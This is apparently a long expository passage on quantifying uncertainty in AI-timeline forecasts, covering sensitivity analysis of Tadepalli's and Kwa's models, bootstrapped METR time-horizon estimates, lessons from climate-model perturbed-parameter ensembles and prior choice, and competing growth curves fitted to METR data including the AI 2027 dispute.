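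Tadepalli varies all six inputs together. For each input he calculates a first-order Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that would disappear on average if he learned that input exactly while the others stayed uncertain. The rate of efficiency progress has an index of 45%, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between the efficiency rate and the other inputs, so he could remove it only by learning both. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the efficiency rate differ by a factor of ten, so Tadepalli concludes that measuring it better is the most useful next step.

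In Tadepalli's model, the growth of the time horizon has an index of roughly zero, although T dominates the example model. He asks whether progress will accelerate, and in 80% of his draws efficiency returns are lower than capability returns, so a faster horizon trend rarely changes the answer. A breakdown therefore applies only to the question the forecaster asked. Progress accelerates by itself in 49% of draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading this result as a probability, because he chose the input distributions to span the published evidence and considers the data too noisy to support a precise one.

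### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's note for METR, from February 2026, is a compact example of the whole procedure applied to AI timelines. The model has two equations. The first is Jones's equation for software efficiency S, with research effort written out in terms of labour and computing power:

rate of change of S = R × S^(1 − β), with R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

R is research output, not the required horizon of the example model. L is human labour and C is computing power. AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, and people work only on the remaining 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and computing power, and β, as before, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

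The second equation gives the automated fraction:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

C × S is effective compute, and E_hac is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Raising automation from 50% to 73% takes an increase in effective compute by a factor of e^(1/v).

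Kwa lists eight inputs but gives only five of them a range:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year, fixed |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| α / (α + ζ), labour's share of the returns | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ, total returns to labour and computing power | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year, fixed |
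| C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058, fixed |

E_hac needs no range of its own because the starting value of f determines it. Kwa draws the five uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions. He calculates α and ζ from the sampled values of labour's share and the total returns, so a draw with a high α will usually have a low ζ. This is another way to create dependence, and it doesn't require a copula.

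In this model AI never automates all of the research, so Kwa forecasts when AI will have automated 99% of it. His median is late 2032 in the summary and mid-2032 later in the text, and he says he does not put much weight on the exact date. He built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours and describes the parameter values as educated guesses.

For the sensitivity analysis, Kwa sets one parameter at a time to a series of values, samples the others and plots the median date. Higher values of β and 1/v delay 99% automation the most. With β at 0.9, the median is still around 2034. Slow automation pushes the median to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. The effect of 1/v is strong because, to go from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute has to grow about 1,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5 and about 240-million-fold if it is 4.2. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 years in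 the first case and 7.5 in the second. Labour's share of the returns matters little because AI is multiplying labour while computing power also grows quickly, so either one drives research forward.

According to Kwa, the two most uncertain parts of the forecast are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks. The runs vary the second through v, but the spread mostly leaves out the first, because every run starts with software efficiency (S) growing fivefold a year. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency on fixed tasks grows about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, with a best guess of 2.5-fold. This measure is defined somewhat differently from S, but if S grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would initially grow 6.5-fold a year instead of 13-fold. At constant rates, it would take more than a third longer to reach any given threshold.

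The fixed paths for labour and computing power have a similar effect. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He defines a wall as growth in computing power and labour slowing around 2030 while researchers find no new methods worth scaling up. He fixed the slowdown in those two inputs, so no run can have an earlier or sharper one, and the runs cannot be used to estimate how likely such a wall is.

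### What Kwa gains and loses by simplifying

Kwa built the model because he found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon. He accepts that a complex model can be more accurate, but thinks it is also more likely to overfit, matching quirks in the data that will not recur. He suspects that nobody can define the time horizon well enough to estimate how its growth will change. He expects AI's uplift to research to be easier to measure directly and to give narrower intervals.

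With only five uncertain inputs, a reader can check each one and see how it affects the result. But the narrower result is only as reliable as the new inputs. A starting f of 0.25 to 0.5 corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. METR's study of coding uplift found 1.04 to 1.2, which is entirely below that range, and a triangular distribution gives no probability to values outside its limits. METR believes the study's result is too low, and coding is only part of AI research, so Kwa's range may well be right, but the distribution should still give some probability to values outside it.

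The model also covers less. It treats programming and research taste as one skill, so Kwa uses it to forecast automation but not how fast AI improves afterwards. It leaves out feedback from the wider economy and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. Most of his simplifications make the forecast later, but one makes it earlier. The model combines labour and computing power as a simple product of powers, so enough computing power can make up for any shortage of labour. Kwa would like to test the model on data from before 2026 but doubts that this is possible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

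### Resampling the data

A forecaster can estimate parameter ranges from the measurements instead of choosing them by judgement. In a bootstrap, the forecaster draws a new dataset at random from the existing one, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the trend again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which items happened to be in the data.

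*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's original time-horizon paper, uses this method to forecast when the 50% horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours. The researchers tested several sources of error separately, including the choice of tasks, the choice of AI models, variation between repeated runs and noise in human completion times, with 10,000 random perturbations for each. They also tried ten combinations of settings for the statistical analysis. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

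The interval is narrow partly because many of the errors affect all models alike. If the sample happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend barely changes. As in the example model, a distant date depends much more on the slope than on the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, and calculate that halving the horizon would delay the one-month milestone by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. But some errors change the slope. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones.

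Kwa and colleagues chose not to model future changes in the trend, which could come from training AI to act over many steps, limits on computing power or AI's own contribution to research. They also chose not to model whether results on METR's tasks carry over to real work. They attribute most of their uncertainty to these two omissions, so the two-year interval leaves most of it out. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the horizon measurements.

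The choice of which period's data to use can affect the forecast more than resampling does. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024 and 2025, much of the probability moved to 2027 and even late 2026. They had little confidence in that version because it included just seven frontier models.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding agents affect the software business, resamples METR's models 10,000 times but not the tasks. Its bands for when AI reaches a one-month or one-year horizon therefore exclude the uncertainty in METR's task sample. The paper presents the dates as an extrapolation that holds only if the trend continues.

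The horizon doubled every 207 days in METR's 2025 paper, but more recently it has doubled every 131 days. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which would happen by summer 2027 at the recent pace. Even at the older pace, the horizon would reach 167 hours in spring 2028, slightly before the start of the paper's 80% interval.

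## Reading the spread: what perturbed-parameter ensembles in climate science show

An interval from resampling one dataset under one equation, like the one in METR's 2025 paper, can be too narrow. Climate scientists faced a similar problem two decades ago. They can run one model with thousands of combinations of parameter values, but then they have to interpret the spread of results. Unlike timeline forecasters, they can check at least some of their answers against a large body of observations.

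Much of this work tries to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The leading models have disagreed about it for decades. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) gives a spread of 1.5 to 6 °C across the models of the time.

### Why climate models have uncertain parameters

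A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and solves equations for how air, water and heat move between them. In the models of the early 2000s, the boxes were about 300 km wide, far larger than most clouds. Modellers therefore use simplified formulas, called parameterisations, to estimate the combined effect of the clouds in a box from its average conditions. The constants in these formulas include the speed at which ice falls and the humidity at which clouds start to form.

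A modern model has hundreds of such constants, and better instruments alone will not determine their values. De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth (2025) explain in *Micro and macro parametric uncertainty in climate change prediction* that some have no directly measurable counterpart, so modellers tune them until the model reproduces the observed climate. Others represent quantities that vary from place to place but have a single value in the model. Even a perfectly measured value may not be the best one to use, because a model that lacks some process can need an inaccurate value elsewhere to compensate. The two errors may no longer cancel in a warmer climate.

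### How to build the ensemble

The team first asks experts on each formula for the lowest and highest plausible values of its parameters. It then chooses which combinations to run, because a full climate model is too slow to run them all. Even 30 parameters with only three values each allow about 200 trillion combinations.

An emulator is a fast statistical model trained on the completed runs to estimate the output for parameter combinations that nobody has run. About five to ten runs per parameter are usually enough to train a useful one, according to *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* (Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues, 2026). A model with 30 uncertain parameters would then need 150 to 300 runs, and the emulator could supply millions of estimates. The emulator has its own errors, which a careful team estimates and adds to the uncertainty.

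Finally, the team compares the output of each version of the model with observations. It can reject any version whose output is too far from the observations, given the uncertainty in both, or it can keep every version and give less weight to those that fit poorly.

### Two ensembles from the same atmosphere

James Murphy and colleagues at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, published an early example in 2004. Their atmospheric model had about 100 parameters, and experts picked the 29 they considered most important. The team changed these one at a time, which gave 53 versions including the standard one. They ran each version with present-day and with doubled carbon dioxide. Then, assuming that the effects of separate changes could be added together, they predicted the results of four million random combinations, drawing each parameter uniformly from the range experts had given it.

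With all combinations weighted equally, climate sensitivity had a 5–95% range of 1.9 to 5.3 °C, according to the UN climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007). Murphy's team then scored each combination on 32 features of the present-day climate, such as cloud, rainfall and air pressure. A combination with an overall error score of e was given a weight of exp(−e²/2), so one with an error of 3 counts about a twelfth as much as one with an error of 2. The weighting raised the lower end of the range from 1.9 to 2.4 °C and the median from 2.9 to 3.5 °C, but barely changed the upper end, which rose from 5.3 to 5.4 °C.

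A year later, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues reported the first results of climateprediction.net in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels*. Members of the public ran a climate model on their home computers for the project, and more than 90,000 had registered. The study varied six parameters that affect clouds and rain, changing several at once. Each simulation spent 15 model years setting up the ocean, 15 with carbon dioxide unchanged, and 15 with it doubled.

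The 2,578 simulations included duplicates, unstable runs and runs that differed only in their starting conditions. After sorting these out, the team had 414 versions of the model. It dropped six of these because their simplified ocean made them cool unrealistically. The rest had sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most were close to the standard model's 3.4 °C, but 4.2% were above 8 °C.

Both teams used the same atmospheric model and the same trial values for the six parameters, but Murphy's 95th percentile was below 5.5 °C, while about one in 24 of Stainforth's versions exceeded 8 °C. This is partly because Murphy's team added up the parameters' separate effects, which do not simply add. Stainforth's team tried the same shortcut on its own runs and found that it systematically underestimated sensitivity, with more than a fifth of its predictions over two standard errors from the simulated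 result. The designs also differed. Murphy's random draws covered each range evenly, while Stainforth's team used only low, middle and high values, so many of its versions combine several extreme settings.

### Why the share of runs is not a probability

The 4.2% depends on which parameters the researchers chose to vary, so it can't be read as the probability that the real Earth would warm by more than 8 °C. Stainforth and colleagues showed this by leaving out some of their runs. The share above 8 °C rose to 4.9% without the model versions that changed the point at which cloud water turns to rain, and fell to zero without those that changed how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds.

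The team compared each version with measured temperature, air pressure, rainfall and two kinds of heat flow. Every version did about as well as other leading models or better, so the team had no basis for rejecting the extreme ones, and they declined to turn their results into a probability distribution.

The share of runs that show a given behaviour also depends on which quantity the modeller samples evenly. In a 2007 RealClimate blog post, *Musings about models*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt points out that sampling a parameter X evenly gives a different distribution of results from sampling 1/X evenly, although the physics is identical. The behaviour might appear in 10% of runs under one design and 30% under the other.

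Climate sensitivity itself is an example. It is inversely proportional to the feedback parameter, which measures how much extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Suppose two modellers know only that sensitivity lies between 1 and 10 °C, and each tries to treat all values equally. One draws sensitivity evenly from that range, and 44% of the draws are above 6 °C. The other draws the feedback parameter evenly between the values that correspond to 1 and 10 °C, and only 7% of the draws give a sensitivity above 6 °C.

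The example model has the same problem. Let the current horizon and the required horizon stay at 3 and 2,000 hours, and suppose we know only that the doubling time is between 2.5 and 6.4 months. We could also describe that pace as a number of doublings per year, or as the factor by which the horizon grows each year. The table shows how often the milestone arrives within three years, depending on what we draw evenly:

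| Quantity drawn evenly | Range | Arrival within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2.5 to 6.4 months | 34% |
| Logarithm of the doubling time | Same limits | 46% |
| Doublings per year | 1.9 to 4.8 | 57% |
| Growth factor per year | 3.7 to 27.9 | 79% |

All four rows use the same equation and limits. Working with logarithms removes one of these ambiguities. The logarithm of the doubling time and the logarithm of doublings per year differ only in sign and a constant, so drawing either one evenly gives the same answer. This is a reason to prefer the lognormal distributions of the previous section, but they are still not neutral, because a forecaster who thinks in yearly growth factors could defend a much earlier date.

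### The dispute over even sampling

A prior is the probability distribution that someone assigns to a parameter before using the data. Bayesian analysis combines the prior with the data to get a new distribution. An estimate can depend on a prior even if its authors never mention one. Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, recounts how David Frame and Myles Allen of Oxford made this point about climate studies at a workshop in 2004.

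A year later, Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005) argued in *Constraining climate forecasts* that any probability for climate sensitivity depends critically on the researcher's prior as well as the observations. They proposed choosing the prior according to what the forecast is for. A forecast of eventual warming should start with a uniform prior on climate sensitivity, while a forecast of this century's warming should start with a uniform prior on the warming that occurs while carbon dioxide is still rising. For this century's warming, they gave a 10–90% range of 1.4 to 4.1 °C for the relevant sensitivity, but the uncertainty about eventual warming stayed large. In 2014 Frame and colleagues corrected an error that Lewis had pointed out, which raised the upper end of the 5–95% range under a uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5 °C.

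*Comment on Frame et al* (2006), by one of their critics, agrees that the prior can matter a great deal, especially when the evidence is weak, and that several natural descriptions of ignorance give very different results. But the critics objected to a uniform prior on sensitivity, which is itself a strong claim. If it runs from 0 to 10 °C, it gives a 40% probability to values above 6 °C before anyone looks at the data. Annan and Hargreaves, whose abstract appears in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), called the properties of this prior unacceptable and found a 95% limit close to 4 °C with assumptions they considered reasonable. The IPCC used uniform priors as its default but noted that they generally give more weight to high sensitivity than priors based on expert judgement, and that it is good practice to try several priors.

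The critics have the better argument when it comes to AI timelines. A forecaster who applied Frame's rule would start with equal probability for every arrival year in some window, so the prior would depend heavily on where the window ends. A window from 2027 to 2050 gives a 17% prior probability of arrival by the end of 2030, while a window from 2027 to 2100 gives 5%. Since the evidence on the required horizon is weak, much of that difference would remain in the forecast.

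Schmidt concludes that people should stop estimating probabilities by counting model runs. That is right for climateprediction.net, where the low, middle and high values were used to explore the model and nobody believed they were equally likely. Tadepalli gives the same warning about his own draws. But the conclusion is too strong for a forecaster who chooses each distribution, and the links between them, to match their beliefs. In that case the share of runs is their probability for the milestone, provided they also accept the equation, which Monte Carlo sampling does not test.

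### Do observations fall inside the ensemble?

Climate scientists can partly test the equations by comparing ensembles with different structures. *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (Yokohata, Annan and colleagues, 2011) examined two multi-model ensembles, with members from research centres around the world, and four perturbed-parameter ensembles. The four came from British, Japanese and American models, had 17 to 128 members each, and varied 13 to 31 parameters.

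The test treats the real world as one more ensemble member. With a nine-member ensemble, the test sorts the nine simulated values and the observed value for one variable at one place from highest to lowest. If the observation behaves like another draw from the ensemble, it is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. Repeating this at points across the globe and counting how often the observation takes each position gives a rank histogram. A flat histogram means the ensemble is reliable. If the observations pile up at both ends, the ensemble is too narrow, and if they gather in the middle, it is too wide. The test does not require the ensemble mean to be accurate. A later section covers that accuracy.

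The multi-model ensembles were broadly reliable at the global scale and, if anything, slightly too wide. The perturbed-parameter ensembles did well on surface temperature and rainfall, but some were too narrow on other variables, including sea-level air pressure and the sunlight that a cloudless atmosphere and the surface reflect to space. Yokohata and colleagues judged the multi-model ensembles superior overall. When they repeated the analysis with a newer generation of models, the perturbed-parameter ensembles again tended to be too narrow.

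The researchers could not tell whether the narrow spread came from using a single model structure or from the way each team had chosen its parameter values. The test also mostly covers the present-day climate, which modellers had already seen when they tuned their models, so an ensemble can pass it and still be wrong about the future.

The sensitivity figures that Yokohata and colleagues collect show the role of model structure more plainly. Varying the parameters gave a range of about 2 to 5 °C for the British model, about 2 to 3 °C for the American model and about 4 to 10 °C for the Japanese model. The American and Japanese ranges don't overlap, so at most one of them can contain the true value. A team with only the Japanese model would have seen a spread of about 6 °C and might have thought it had allowed for plenty of uncertainty, but its range would have excluded the entire American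 range.

A shared structure can also produce misleading relationships. In *Constraining Climate Sensitivity from the Seasonal Cycle in Surface Temperature* (2006), Knutti, Meehl and colleagues trained a neural network on the climateprediction.net runs and found a relation between climate sensitivity and the size of the temperature difference between seasons. Seasonal temperatures can be measured, so such a relation would narrow the estimate of sensitivity. But Yokohata and colleagues note that the multi-model ensemble did not reproduce the strong relationship, so it may have been a feature of one model's equations.

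### Small and large errors in a parameter

A full climate model is too slow for studying some basic questions about ensembles, so de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth used a system of only five equations. Three describe the strength of the atmosphere's westerly wind and the large eddies that carry heat towards the pole. The other two describe the differences in ocean temperature and salt between the equator and the pole. The fast, chaotic atmosphere and the slow ocean affect each other, and a gradual rise in the heating contrast represents climate change.

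The study separates two kinds of parametric uncertainty. Under micro-parametric uncertainty, the possible error in a parameter's value is much smaller than the value. Under macro-parametric uncertainty, the error can be as large as the value, which can happen if modellers tuned the parameter to make up for a process their model leaves out.

The researchers compared these ensembles with initial-condition ensembles, in which every run has the same parameters but starts from a slightly different state. In a chaotic system, such runs still drift apart. Small parameter errors produced standard deviations more than 2.5 to 3.5 times as high as in the initial-condition ensembles, for both fast and slow variables. Large parameter errors could have an even greater effect, depending on which parameters the researchers changed and which output they examined.

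A five-equation model is far from a real climate model and further still from AI research, so these ratios have no direct use in a timeline forecast, but the distinction between micro and macro uncertainty does. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time is close to a micro uncertainty, with an error of about 20% either way. The required horizon, which ranges from 200 to 20,000 hours in the example model, is clearly a macro uncertainty. A forecaster who takes statistical intervals from published fits and applies them to every parameter would treat the required horizon as a micro uncertainty too.

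De Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth also describe runs with different starting states as possible histories of the same planet, and runs with different parameters as slightly different planets with slightly different laws. Only one planet exists. Similarly, AI's horizon grows at some actual pace, whether constant or changing. If it doubles every three months in some runs and every six in others, the spread describes what the forecaster doesn't know about that pace, rather than events that chance will choose between.

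### What these ensembles are good for

Although the spread is not neutral about either parameters or structure, Carslaw and colleagues argue that climate scientists should spend even more computing time on it. Over the past few decades, models have become far more detailed, and the number of standard comparison experiments has grown from two to 322, but the models still disagree substantially about climate sensitivity and the effects of clouds. The extra detail makes simulations look more like the real world, but it also adds uncertain processes that are hard to check.

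A multi-model ensemble mixes differences in structure and parameter values with natural variability, so researchers can't easily tell why two models disagree. Varying the parameters within each model separates these causes. If the two models' ranges overlap, different parameter values may explain the disagreement, and if they don't, the equations are a more likely cause. Carslaw and colleagues also cite studies in which one model's parameter uncertainty was about as large as the spread across many models. This does not contradict Yokohata's result, because an ensemble can be wide in one variable and still miss the observations in another.

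For our purposes, perturbed-parameter ensembles are most useful for finding errors in a model's equations. If a team has tried the whole plausible range of every parameter and the model still cannot reproduce an observation, tuning will not fix the error. The same is true if one observation requires a high value of a parameter and another requires a low one. A single tuned model can hide such problems, since its developers may have chosen a setting that fits the first observation and accepted a poor fit to the second. Developers can also use the ensemble to check whether different values of the existing parameters would remove an error before they add a new process to the model.

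Carslaw and colleagues call for more of these ensembles in an opinion article, which is to be expected because many of them work with ensembles. But their case depends only on an ensemble being a useful tool for understanding a model. That is much easier to defend than treating the share of runs with a given result as its probability.

### What carries over to AI timelines

Timeline models run so quickly that forecasters rarely need an emulator or Murphy's shortcut of adding up separate effects. They can still repeat Stainforth's exercise of leaving out one parameter's variation, and publish the results. In the example model, 14% of runs take more than five years to reach the milestone. Holding the required horizon at its median lowers that share to 10%, while holding the doubling time at its median lowers it to 2%. The late tail, like the overall spread, depends mainly on the doubling time.

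Weighting runs by their fit to observations only partly works for AI timelines. Forecasters can use METR's record to rule out some doubling times, but they can't use it to rule out any value of the required horizon, because nobody has observed an AI reaching the milestone and no past measurement depends on that value. The weighting therefore leaves the forecaster's chosen distribution for the required horizon unchanged. The same is true of parameters such as the horizon an automated coder needs, or the value of research taste once AI exceeds the best people.

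Climate modellers also start from better-established equations than AI forecasters do. Williamson and colleagues note that many of a climate model's equations are well known, and that structural uncertainty comes largely from parameterisations, the formulas for processes too small for the model to represent. The laws governing the movement of air will still hold in a warmer world. Almost everything in a timeline model, by contrast, resembles a parameterisation. Jones's equation for research progress, for example, describes past patterns in how research effort leads to new ideas, and nobody knows whether it will hold when AI does most of the research.

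The amount of evidence differs just as much. Murphy's team varied 29 parameters and checked the results against 32 features of the climate, most of them maps of the whole globe. Neighbouring points on a map tend to have similar values, so the maps provide far fewer independent checks than they appear to, but they still test many parts of the model. The 2025 version of the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and the data available to check it were a short series of time horizons and a few contested estimates of coding uplift. That is too little data for a meaningful rank histogram, so Yokohata's test of whether observations fall inside the ensemble as often as they should has no equivalent for AI timelines yet.

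Climate forecasters, like AI forecasters, have no run of past cases to learn from, whereas weather forecasters do. This is because the future climate will happen only once, as Williamson and colleagues point out, and the same is true of the arrival of an automated coder.

Some ensembles that varied the parameters of a single climate model were too narrow, even with known physics and global observations. A forecaster therefore has little reason to trust the spread of one timeline model, and a wide spread can still miss the truth, as the Japanese climate model's did. Before deciding how much uncertainty to add for what every model omits, the forecaster can try other equations. METR's doubling time is much shorter for recent models than for the whole period since 2019, and no constant value fits both, so a different curve may already fit the record better.

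## Testing different curve shapes against the same record

In the example model, every doubling takes four months, but no single doubling time fits METR's whole record. A forecaster can let the doubling time change over time. Several such curves pass close to the same past measurements, but some reach the milestone years later than others and some never reach it.

### Four curves from one starting point

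Suppose each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The first takes T months, the second T × (1 − a), the third T × (1 − a)², and so on. Adding up n of these terms, which form a geometric series, gives:

months to the milestone = T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

The example model needs 9.4 doublings to get from 3 hours to 2,000, and its first doubling takes 4 months. If a is 0.1, the milestone comes after about 25 months, in June 2028, a year earlier than with a constant doubling time. If a is −0.1, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, and the milestone comes after 58 months, in March 2031.

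The accelerating curve also has an end date. As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for any number of doublings stays below T / a, which is 40 months here. The horizon becomes infinite in September 2029, and the formula is undefined after that. By then, the curve has passed any finite horizon the milestone could require.

Growth can also level off. A common S-shaped curve with a ceiling of K hours is:

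horizon after t months = K / (1 + (K / H − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

The horizon doubles about every T months while it is far below the ceiling, then grows more slowly until it levels off. The milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, so it never arrives if the ceiling is 1,000 hours. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, it arrives after 41.5 months, only four months later than with no ceiling.

| Shape of growth | Time to 2,000 hours (one working year) | Time to 260,000 hours (130 working years) |
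|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 25 months | 33 months |
| Constant doubling time | 37.5 months | 66 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 58 months | 151 months |
| Ceiling at 1,000 hours | Never | Never |

The longer milestone is 130 years of work, the horizon Lifland thought an automated coder would need. Reaching it takes eight months longer than reaching the one-year milestone on the accelerating curve, 28 months longer with constant doublings and almost eight years longer on the slowing curve. The curve's shape therefore also determines how much the other inputs matter. A forecaster who is sure of acceleration has little reason to study the required horizon, although it accounted for 35% of the variance when the doubling time was constant.

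### Four shapes fitted to METR's data

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, tried this on real measurements. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then fits a trend through the horizons. The reanalysis does both at once, using a method from educational testing that gives each student an ability, and each exam question a difficulty and a number for how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. The AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes people, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

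The author then let ability follow one of four curves over the models' release dates. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, which came out at 4.3 months. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can either accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets:

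| Shape | One working month | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

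The constant and quadratic curves give dates that are ten months apart for a horizon of one month of work and 31 months apart for a horizon of 125 years. A forecaster who fitted only the constant curve would have published an interval for the 125-year horizon that starts in June 2031, a year and a half after the quadratic curve's average date.

All four curves fit the data about equally well. The author compared them by expected log predictive density with leave-one-out cross-validation (ELPD-LOO). This method leaves out each result in turn, fits the statistical model to the others, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted models give to the missing results. A shortcut usually avoids refitting the model thousands of times. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points, which is a tiny average difference per result because there are more than 200 tasks for each AI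 model.

This near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score hardly tests the trend. If we remove one of GPT-5's results, its results on the other tasks still largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve we use. A harder test would remove every AI model released after some date and compare each curve's predictions with those models' actual results.

The author also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at some date, like the accelerating version of the example model. The estimate of that date barely moved from the prior, so the data contain almost no information about it. But the fitted power law accelerates, and the author concludes that, at least within that model, the data do not support slowing growth. The author warns that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats METR's human completion times as exact.

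Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the reanalysis had left out the early data. METR's record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and he expected some of the four shapes to fit the older models badly. He guessed that a constant doubling time and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full record best. The author refitted all four curves to all the available data and again found scores within about 3 points of each other. But the longer record has a visible kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and no single smooth curve fits it well.

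Korenblit later fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in early 2024, where the slope rises from 0.41 to 3.14. When Korenblit weighted the candidate curves by how well they predict in combination, this one got 64% of the weight. That supports Kwa's point that the early data matter, but not his guess about which curve fits them best. After a break the pace is constant again, whereas on a smooth accelerating curve doublings keep getting faster. The forecast is therefore the same as the example model's until another break occurs, and the fit doesn't indicate when that might be.

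### S-curves and their ceilings

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) uses the same record to argue that growth may soon level off. It fits an S-curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models and puts the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at 6 June 2025. METR had reported that such a fit puts this point far in the future.

Their S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like, because they chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. On a scale of minutes, an error of 30 minutes on a two-hour horizon adds 900 to the sum of squares, while putting GPT-4 at 8 minutes instead of 4 adds only 16. The few newest models therefore determine almost the whole curve. On a logarithmic scale, doubling GPT-4's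 horizon would be the larger error.

A curve of this kind reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025. Two months later, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling cannot be far above four and a half hours. New data ruled out this particular curve in the month the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and even the lower end of its wide interval, 5 hours, is above that ceiling.

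The paper's broader argument does not depend on that fit. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast. They also propose a model in which the horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, which developers began training explicitly starting with OpenAI's o1. In this model, the inflection points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves first grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, and finally levels off. Steady past growth could therefore have come from a series of technologies that each reached its limit, and continued growth would need new ones. METR's horizon estimates since May have been too unreliable to check the June 2026 date.

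Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks failed forecasts that a trend was about to turn, and puts the paper first. Yearly predictions that the growth of solar power would level out come second. These examples are a good reason not to predict when a trend will level out from a slight bend in the latest data. But the list includes only forecasts that failed, so it can't show how often exponential growth continues. The S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have passed every test so far. After 20 months it reaches 88 hours, compared with 96 for constant doublings, and no current measurement could detect that difference.

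### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The choice of shape was also central to a dispute about the model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and has since replaced. The model forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In its simpler version, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took about 4.5 months. The model assigned a 45% probability to accelerating growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

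In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines model. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes but defended the model's large weight on acceleration.

titotal objected that the 10% was the same in every accelerating run, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, T / a is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years wherever it starts. The example model behaves in the same way. Cutting today's horizon from 3 hours to 3 seconds delays the milestone by 47 months with constant doublings, but by less than 11 months on the accelerating curve.

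The reply was that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard it is to double the horizon should depend on how capable AI already is. Lowering the starting horizon then moves the whole curve to a later date. In the example model, the first doubling from 3 seconds would take about 14 months instead of 4, and the milestone would be more than ten years away. This answers the objection, but it means a forecaster can't sample the starting horizon and the first doubling time independently.

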